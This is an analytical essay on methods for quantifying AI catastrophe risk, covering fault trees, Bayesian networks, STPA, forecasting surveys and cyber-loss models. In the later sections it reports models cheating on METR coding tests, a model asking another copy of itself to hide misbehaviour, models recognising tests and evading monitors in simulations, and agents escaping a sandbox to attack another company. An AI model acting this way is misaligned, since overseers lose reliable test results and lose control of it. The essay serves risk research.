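Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied these diagrams to an AI much more intelligent than people in every respect. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, it develops into a superintelligence that could take over the world, and the superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

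- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

So far this is another chain, but OR gates below it lead to different routes. Somebody might build a seed AI from a new design or by copying a human brain. Copying a brain needs an AND gate, because researchers would have to scan the brain, convert the scan to digital form and run the result. Many branches also have an "other" box for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Including these boxes is honest, but there is little basis for assigning them probabilities. The reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* had the same worry about reactors, which people understand far better.

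The paper also uses influence diagrams, networks that include decisions as well as events, to show where people could intervene. A review board might have more power over a large project to imitate the brain than over an AI that emerges from existing networks. Encouraging safety research could affect 30 points in the tree, and the effect might differ at each.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of the numbers too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were unsure even about parts of the tree's structure. Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to correction, and anything else. Barrett and Baum marked the gate for these measures "AND/OR?" because one might be enough, since an AI that accepts correction might not need safe goals at the start, but all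 might be necessary, since safe goals are little use if they change later.

Suppose each of the four measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any of them fails, with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The answers differ by a factor of more than 90, even though the forecaster's estimate for each measure is the same. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. With equal weights, the result is 38%, which is a fair summary of the forecaster's uncertainty but isn't close to either answer.

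Gates are easy to get wrong even without such doubts. They write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail "or" if the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail, but their next sentence joins these conditions with "and". Only "and" makes sense, since either safeguard would be enough to stop a takeover. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, using "or" would raise the calculated probability of containment failure from 25% to 75%.

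### Bands instead of failure rates

Barrett and Baum thought that analysing an AI catastrophe was not fundamentally different from analysing other technological disasters. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are less confident that the old tools will work unchanged. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. Its behaviour may also change when developers retrain it, and an AI system can fail in ways that no diagram included. The paper compares modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

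Their framework therefore starts from the AI system's features instead of its components. These features fall into four categories: what the system can do (capabilities); what it knows about particular fields (domain knowledge); what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use tools or reach the internet (affordances); and the areas of life it could affect (impact domains). Assessors work through these categories systematically so that they don't consider only widely discussed dangers. They look for harm from the system's incompetence as well as its competence, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts.

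Assessors then trace pathways between capabilities and harms in both directions. They might start with skill at writing software and ask what harm it could lead to, or start with a power supply failure and ask which capabilities and access would make it possible. For each scenario, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

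Bands reflect the uncertainty better than a figure like 0.37% when the evidence is a few tests and some expert opinion, but they can hide progress. If a band runs from 0.1% to 1%, a safeguard that cuts a risk by three quarters, from 0.8% to 0.2%, leaves it in the same band. The main advantage of the nuclear method was that engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves, even though they had none for meltdowns. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a more careful way to collect judgements about AI, but most of the numbers will still come from those judgements rather than from measured failure rates.

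### How a Bayesian network changes its answer

A Bayesian network is more flexible than a fault tree. Each variable is a "node" with two or more possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first node's state affects the probabilities of the second node's states. The nodes with arrows pointing to a given node are its "parents". Every node with parents has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A fault tree is the special case in which every entry in these tables is 0 or 100%.

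Suppose a security team thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals have a powerful new AI tool that writes phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords) and helps with break-ins. If the criminals have it, the chance of a major data theft this year is 30%, and otherwise it is 5%. The overall chance of a theft is therefore 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10%.

The team also counts how many phishing messages people report. The tool would make an increase more likely, but so would a new scheme that makes reporting easier. The team thinks there is a 25% chance that such a scheme has started. The node for reports has two parents, so its table has four rows.

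| Criminals have the tool | Reporting scheme has started | Chance that reports increase |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| No | No | 10% |

Averaging over the uncertainty about the scheme, reports have a 60% chance of increasing if the criminals have the tool and a 20% chance if they don't. Now the count comes in, and reports have increased. By Bayes' theorem,

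P(tool, given increase) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 43%.

The chance of a theft rises with it, from 10% to 0.43 × 0.30 + 0.57 × 0.05, or about 16%.

The team then learns that the reporting scheme has started, which partly explains the increase. The team now uses the "yes" rows for the scheme, and the chance that criminals have the tool falls to (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50), or 31%. The chance of a theft falls to about 13%. If the team hadn't known whether reports had increased, learning about the scheme would not have changed the chance of a theft. A forecaster working without a network could easily overlook the effect of the scheme on the estimate for theft, or adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

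The calculation also runs from effects to causes. If a major theft had happened before the team had any other evidence, the chance that criminals had the tool would have risen from 20% to 60%.

### A network for AI-enabled phishing

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose such networks for judging when an AI system makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. AI companies have published their own danger thresholds, but many depend on words like "meaningful" and treat a system as either over the line or safe. A network would give a probability of being over it, which companies and perhaps regulators could watch as new evidence arrived. (Other cyber models follow the steps of an attack instead.)

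A model of phishing, for example, could include nodes for how realistic AI-written messages are, how well AI can choose and research victims, how much of an attack it can automate, and how many attacks there are. In one illustration, the node for the increase in attacks due to AI has four possible states and might depend on the availability of offensive AI tools and the quality of phishing detection.

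In one experiment, an AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help got 54% of them to click on a link. Human experts did about as well, while the rate for ordinary phishing was 12%. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. But people who click on a link haven't necessarily lost anything, and attacks could have increased for many reasons besides AI. Security companies also have a motive to exaggerate the threat, as Jackson and colleagues point out. A Bayesian network can distinguish these possibilities only if someone includes a node for each and estimates its probabilities.

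The proposal is closer to a plan than to a working model. It describes how to build a network and which evidence could inform it, but leaves several steps, including how to combine that evidence, for further research. It argues that networks suit unprecedented dangers because they don't need a record of past catastrophes. Researchers have used networks this way for ship collisions and for chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants. Without such a record, the probabilities have to come from knowledge of the system's parts. Chemical engineers know a good deal about how fire spreads from one tank to the next, but for AI that kind of knowledge is often missing too.

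### Loops and large tables

An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop. If A affects B and B affects C, C can't affect A. This makes AI risk awkward to model, because attackers find a new method, defenders block it, and attackers respond. Accidents also prompt laws, which affect later accidents. A modeller can avoid the loop by making a copy of each variable for every month, so that this month's attacks affect next month's defences. But a model with ten variables then needs 120 nodes to cover a year. The alternatives are to rebuild the network often or to simulate the attackers and defenders individually.

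The tables also grow quickly, because each extra parent with two states doubles the number of rows. A node with two such parents needs four rows, one with five needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. If the node has four states, as in the phishing example, each row needs three numbers (the fourth follows, because they add up to 100%). With ten parents, that makes 3,072 numbers for a single node, which is too many for an expert to estimate carefully. Modellers can reduce the work by assuming that each parent has a separate effect, but the model then leaves out interactions between parents.

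Even if every table is complete, its numbers are uncertain, and their errors may be correlated. For example, an AI system that is better than expected at writing malicious software will probably also be better than expected at hiding it. A model with n uncertain numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, which is 10 pairs for five numbers and 45 for ten. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume there are no such correlations, which they think is rarely justified. Some workshop participants doubted that complicated models were worth building with so little data. A smaller model leaves more out, but people can examine every number in it.

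### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some safety engineers object to adding up failures, because accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999. When its legs unfolded, they jolted sensors meant to detect the ground. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs, sensors and software each met their specifications, so a list of components and their failure rates wouldn't have included the accident.

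System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of looking for such accidents. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, receives information about a process and gives instructions to keep it within safe limits. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and with which information, and ask how each instruction could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, given too late or stopped too soon. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these failures.

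*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025; a different Barrett from the one who worked with Baum) applies this to AI. One of its examples is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Such an agent might flag suspicious messages for a human analyst, who checks them and can switch the agent off. If traffic grows, the agent flags more messages, as its developers intended. The analyst still checks every one, as the rules require, but now has only a few seconds for each and approves nearly all of them. Nobody is really controlling the agent any more, even though nothing has broken. Someone using STPA would have asked what information the analyst needs to control the agent and how long it takes to use it.

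STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't produce a p(doom). It can show that the overloaded analyst is a danger, but not whether this is more likely than a stolen password or whether preventing either is worth a million dollars. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that it can. They consider one simple type of control system, don't try to address whether an AI's goals match people's, and leave open whether the method would work for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

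The objection is strongest against models that only list parts and their failure rates. A Bayesian network can include an interaction between working parts, such as the effect of heavy traffic on the analyst's attention, if someone has identified it. STPA is a good way to identify such interactions, so a risk modeller could use it to choose the nodes and then look elsewhere for the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, similarly combine two approaches, using probabilities for ordinary risks and firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give such guarantees for AI, because developers don't understand the inner workings of their systems well enough.

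## Why future AI behaviour is hard to turn into a variable

Engineers building a fault tree for a reactor can estimate a pump's failure rate by recording how often pumps break. The corresponding number in a model of AI catastrophe is something like the probability that a system seeks power, and that system may not exist for another ten years. Chains, fault trees and Bayesian networks all require such a number, and a better diagram doesn't make it easier to estimate. Some of the difficulty arises before measurement, because people who seem to be estimating the same probability often have different events in mind.

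### What exactly is supposed to happen

Participants in the workshop on the Analytica model found several of its terms too vague to quantify. They wanted to break "advanced capabilities" into measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda, but disagreed about which mattered most. The order in which AI systems acquire skills could also matter, and a variable whose only values are "advanced" and "not advanced" can't represent it. An AI that understands its own situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people, fail, and so alert them to the danger. Another might understand too little about the world to take it over but still have the technical skills to design a biological weapon.

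Participants were unsure whether the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise should include money people spend defending themselves, even though this figure looks like the most measurable item in the chain.

The premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones caused participants more trouble. To make the rest of the argument follow, they took it to mean that at least one unsafe system exists and that any given system in use has a fair chance of being unsafe. Very different worlds fit that description. In one, careful developers already have powerful, safe AI and use it for defence. In another, small disasters have provoked a strong public response. In others, a dangerous system appears so suddenly that nobody has time to respond, or all the systems are unsafe and take over gradually.

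Suppose a forecaster considers these four worlds equally likely and puts the chance of serious damage in them at 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. Her answer for the next step should be the average, 50%, which is at least 30 points off in each world. If she then learns that careful developers got there first, her estimate should fall to 10%, but the chain has no place to record this. Several participants suggested splitting the premise into two numbers, one for how likely people are to build unsafe systems and another for how hard it is to build safe ones, which would help with some of these cases.

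Borrowing numbers from better-studied questions is also risky, because those questions may be about different systems. Most forecasts of AI progress concern AGI, which forecasters often define by a set of tests, while Carlsmith's chain of probabilities concerns systems that can plan and gain power. An AI might match people at every task that takes less than a minute of thought and still lack nearly all the abilities needed for a takeover.

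Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the previous survey. AI Impacts isn't sure what causes the gap, although differences in definition and framing probably contribute. A modeller who takes a date from the survey can therefore choose between two answers from the same group of researchers that are 56 years apart.

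Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions adopted the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and some told respondents to assume that machines could outperform people. Such assumptions are normal in conditional probabilities, and even researchers who think the assumption will never come true can answer. Dietterich's objection is stronger when someone later quotes the answer without the assumption.

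The harm needs as careful a definition as the technology. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost every realistic way to influence the future. These outcomes can overlap, so adding their probabilities can overstate the total risk. If the probabilities are 2%, 3% and 5%, the chance of at least one outcome could be anything from 5% to 10%. Permanence is also hard to establish, since a society that hasn't recovered after a century might recover after two.

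Sienicki and Sienicki also separate existential outcomes that follow a great catastrophe from those that don't:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe).

A model that begins with a disaster leaves out the last term, which covers cases where people hand decisions over to AI one at a time, each for a good reason, until they can't take them back.

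The time limit also greatly affects the probability. A constant risk of 0.1% a year amounts to 1% over a decade, 7% by 2100 and 63% over a thousand years. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider a probability uninformative without its time limit, and warn against directly combining estimates that use different time limits or outcomes.

News reports often put such estimates side by side. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives two figures of 10% within a few lines. Hinton's is for AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. The figure from the survey of 272 experts is for a catastrophe within five years that might kill a million people, about one in 8,000 of the world's population.

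### No past cases and no theory

A forecaster who has defined the event still needs somewhere to get its probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a number can convince a sceptic if it rests on past cases or on a theory, and that extinction caused by AI has neither. (They consider forecasters' track records separately.)

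Some past cases are better than others for estimating the probability of a new event. Earlier tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers an insurer compares him with, which is accurate enough for insurance. In 2015, when Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, a forecaster could have compared its situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. The comparisons suggested for AI are even looser. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we can learn anything from the extinction of animals or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

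A theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroid impacts. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. Suppose that impacts ten times as energetic are always eight times as rare. If impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, impacts a million times as energetic should happen about once in 260,000 years. Astronomers can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, and therefore how often one should happen. This method works because large impacts follow the same physics as small ones, whereas the danger from AI depends on inventions and political decisions.

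The equivalent for AI would be to count accidents so far and extrapolate to one that kills everyone. Freitas-Groff tried this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and estimated a probability of at most about 0.1% over fifty years, but called the calculation tenuous and the fit poor. Accidents were only one of several reference classes he collected.

| What AGI might resemble | What he measured | Range |
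|---|---|---|
| A new and more capable species | Share of other species that it drives to extinction | 0 to 67% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources that they control | 4.7% to 50% |

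No invention has wiped out humanity, so for the third row he used a standard formula for events that have never happened. After n inventions and no extinctions, it gives a probability of 0.5 / (n + 1). His lowest figure corresponds to 81 inventions and his highest to about seven. The difference seems to come from counting either individual inventions or broad categories of them, so the choice of how to group inventions changes the estimate by a factor of ten. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had killed everyone.

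Depending on how he combined the classes, Freitas-Groff estimated the probability of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He estimated that AGI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources. The second range can't serve as a p(doom), because AGI might control a large share of those resources and use them in ways that people like.

Critics of this approach call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his collection, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

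That is a modest gain. Freitas-Groff's highest estimate for extinction is more than 1,600 times his lowest, so the classes can't settle an argument between people who say 0.1% and 10%. They do give anyone who says one in a billion, or 90%, some reason to explain why none of the comparisons applies. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and encourages readers to adjust the figures.

### A trend for task length but not for goals

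Researchers can forecast some inputs to a risk model from past data. For example, they can plot the computing power used to train each AI system and extend the line. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes similar plots of the "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes and described the improvement as "on-trend".

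A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much harder to measure. METR (2026) tested it on over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

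| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first score puts the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If time horizons doubled every four months, say, the choice of scoring rule could shift the result by a year and a half of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals partly on other test results, which OpenAI had supplied, and partly on the long-term trend.

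There may be no single correct rule for scoring cheating. A company that wants to know whether the model can replace an honest programmer should count it as failure. Someone who wants to know whether the model could break out of a secure computer has reason to count some of it as success, because breaking out also requires finding and exploiting a flaw. The time horizon therefore needs a definition that suits the risk being estimated, even though it is measured in hours and has a value for each past model.

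The goals of an AI system that nobody has built have no unit of measurement and no record of past values. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and they write it as a subtraction. But they add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand for now.

Even if every model so far had been harmless, that record would not solve this problem, because none of those models could have overpowered humanity. The first system that could would be in a new situation. Past behaviour is still some evidence of how it would act, especially if developers keep using similar training methods, but it is much weaker evidence than a series of measurements of the same quantity.

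For current models, a forecaster can partly avoid the question of goals. METR focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because it thinks limited capability is at present a more important barrier to catastrophe than good alignment. A model that can't take over is safe in that respect whatever its goals are. As capabilities improve, more of the estimate has to depend on goals, which are harder to measure.

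Even a well-measured trend can change, and a straight line drawn through past data leaves out factors that could speed progress up or hold it back. Progress may speed up sharply if AI starts to do much of the research that improves AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that developers would soon fit the equivalent of six years of progress, from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report also gives reasons to doubt such a speed-up. For example, researchers have to manage vague goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a new method has improved a model.

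### When a model can recognise the test

Developers can at least test their existing systems, but an AI model, unlike a pump, may detect that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

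METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of observed faults is therefore a difficult variable, since a fall from twenty to two could mean either that the developer has fixed the model or that the model has become better at hiding its faults.

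A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has dangerous goals. A model without them passes the safety tests 95% of the time, and a model with them passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has dangerous goals falls to

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 2.6%.

Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 19%. The developer can't tell from a pass which of these calculations to use. METR says that outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems to check whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

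### Predicting failures in a simulation

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to show in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that tests can still predict dangerous behaviour. They started from the idea in criminology that harmful acts require a motive, the ability to carry them out and weak control. For AI, they call these factors misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion.

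The "loss-of-control score" combines three factors, motive, capability and evasion, which are divided into 13 narrower aspects. Motive includes self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Capability covers acting without help, cyberattacks and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Evasion includes deception, sabotage and sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test). A set of 29 tasks measures these aspects and produces a score for each factor. Multiplying the three scores gives the overall score, so a model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12.

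Huang and colleagues then needed failures to predict, so they wrote 20 scenarios with 20 versions each, or 400 cases, and tested 13 models on them in contained environments. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful act and another AI, acting as the monitor, missed it. In one scenario, an AI agent short of memory on a shared computer can shut down a competing program and describe this to the monitor as routine maintenance.

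Models with higher scores failed more often. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84. It fell to 0.57 across individual combinations of model and scenario, so the score predicts which models are risky better than it predicts where a particular model will fail. General ability didn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less.

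The correlation of 0.84 is based on only 13 models. With 13 independent cases, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and these models aren't fully independent, since five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Part of the correlation may also come from the design, because the researchers built each scenario out of the same aspects they had measured.

It is also unclear how far the failures reveal a model's own goals. In one published example, the researchers instruct the model to copy malicious code to a hidden folder before deleting the original. A model that does this has shown that it will follow a harmful instruction, but it wouldn't necessarily do the same without one. Acting this way without being instructed is closer to what most people fear from a loss of control.

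The scores aren't probabilities. They ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, yet one of the Qwen models failed in 32% of cases. Someone who wants a probability for a risk model has to convert the score first, and a high correlation alone doesn't show how.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the score against simulations, not real losses of control, and they call for more realistic simulations. They had little choice, since a real loss of control might be irreversible by the time anyone could observe it. There is also reason to be cautious about their results. Models scored 0.71 on average for situational awareness but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. This could mean that models recognise monitoring and mostly don't act on it, or that some of them recognised these tests and adjusted their behaviour.

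The measurements changed when the researchers trained or ran the models differently. One Qwen model's motive score rose from 0.29 to 0.39 when it reasoned before answering. Extra training aimed at another's worst weaknesses lowered its failure rate from 32% to 25%, and telling the monitor what to look for lowered it further, to 22%. This makes forecasting harder, because each score applies to only one version of a model in one mode, and the next round of training could change it. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol several months before the framework appeared in November 2026.

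### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AI catastrophe, unlike one of a volcanic eruption, can make the predicted event less likely, because people who hear it may slow down, spend more on safety or pass laws. The events of 2026 show how quickly people can respond. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers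 favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

Nobody can say how much of this was a response to forecasts and how much to the attack itself. A call for slower development also does not mean that development has slowed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thought the calls were inadequate because companies could stop on their own.

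In principle, a forecaster can allow for the reaction by looking for a figure that stays right after people have read it. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to remove half a point of risk. Publishing 20% cuts the risk to 10%, so that forecast is too high. Publishing 10% cuts the risk only to 15%, so that forecast is too low. The forecast that stays right is 13.3%, because 20 − 0.5 × 13.3 is about 13.3.

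Finding that figure requires knowing how people will react, and even the direction of their reaction is uncertain. A government that hears AI may soon be powerful enough to defeat humanity could ban it, or try to build it before a rival does. Forecasters may react too. Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, now works at Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania, he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. His estimate presumably already allows for that work, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the risk if nobody tried to reduce it.

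Some survey questions specify how people react to the danger. The experts who gave a 10% probability to a million deaths had to assume that nobody introduced more safeguards. The organisers of the Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question, and their audience gave much higher answers than AI researchers had in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests several other reasons for the gap, including more than two years of AI progress, so the effect of the added word is unknown. An estimate that assumes no reaction can help people decide whether to react, but it is misleading when presented as a forecast, since people seldom ignore a danger completely.

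People also have to notice a danger before they can respond to it. The OpenAI researchers who ran the July test didn't know that their agents were breaking into Hugging Face, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. A model in which early accidents lead to stricter rules needs a separate probability that somebody notices the accident in time.

### Routes on nobody's list

A risk model includes only the routes to disaster that its builder has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that for small risks, the chance of an error in the estimate often matters more than the estimate. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it omits something important and that the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's answer, and nearly all of it comes from the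 two guessed figures of 1%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that forecasts which allow for such errors are bound to be guesses, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. The problem matters less for larger estimates, since the same two guesses would barely change an estimate of 5%.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list of possible disasters. It sorts them into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. People tend to overlook the last group because of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

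Their remedy combines storytelling with insurance. One team writes a detailed account of a disaster, including who does what and in which order. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the disaster is and how much it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with lessons from real events, publishes the result and commissions another story. Each round moves at least one disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

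American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme gave them a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, with a light wind from the south-west. No such attack has happened, but the insurers had to estimate how much they would lose if it did. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway during the morning rush hour.

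If the underwriters give a new scenario a 1 in 500 chance per year and a cost of $50 billion, it adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relied only on past disasters would add nothing for it.

Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well, because underwriters can question each step of a detailed story more easily than a vague dread of AI. That may be true of a single story, but Tversky and Koehler's experiments suggest that a long list would have the opposite effect, since people gave higher totals when asked about causes of death separately. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is sensible because nobody then assesses their own story. The underwriters must also decide how many similar disasters each story represents, because the chance of a bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, and they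 need the chance of an attack of that general kind.

The insurers in the terrorism exercise estimated only the losses, which is easier than estimating the probability. They could look up what the buildings were worth and how many people worked in them, and scientists understand how caesium spreads. For a scenario about a power-seeking AI, underwriters would also have to estimate how likely such an AI is, and they have no better data on that than anyone else.

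## Where the numbers come from

Underwriters have data on cybercrime but almost none on power-seeking AI. Criminals attack companies every day, victims add up their losses, and researchers regularly test how well AI systems can hack. Cybercrime is therefore a good case for tracing how evidence becomes a number in a risk model. The most detailed attempt to model the risk of cyber attacks that misuse AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

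AI companies mostly base their safety rules on what a system can do, so a high enough score on a hacking test triggers extra safeguards. Touzet and colleagues object that such a score is only an input to a risk model. Nobody can tell from a score of 60% how many companies will lose their data. SaferAI wants to be able to say with 90% confidence, for example, that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if an AI scores above a certain level.

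### Six steps to a yearly loss

1. *Choose the scenarios.* Attackers, targets and types of attack can combine in hundreds of ways. SaferAI dropped the unrealistic and repetitive combinations and kept nine.
2. *Break each scenario into parts.* These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is divided again into the steps of the attack, such as getting into a network or stealing data.
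3. *Set a baseline.* This gives every part a value for a world in which AI is no real help to attackers.
4. *Choose the evidence.* For each part, the modellers pick a test of AI ability that seems relevant to it.
5. *Estimate the uplift.* Experts judge how each part would change if attackers had an AI that could pass the test up to a given level.
6. *Simulate.* A computer turns the experts' answers into distributions and combines them.

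Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is

100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year.

The 2% might come from three steps. The attackers get into the network 40% of the time, then run malicious software without being stopped 25% of the time, then reach valuable data 20% of the time, and 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.02. Now AI becomes available. Fifty more groups join in because the work has become easier, and better software raises the second step to 37.5%, so that 3% of attacks succeed:

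150 × 10 × 0.03 × $1 million = $45 million a year.

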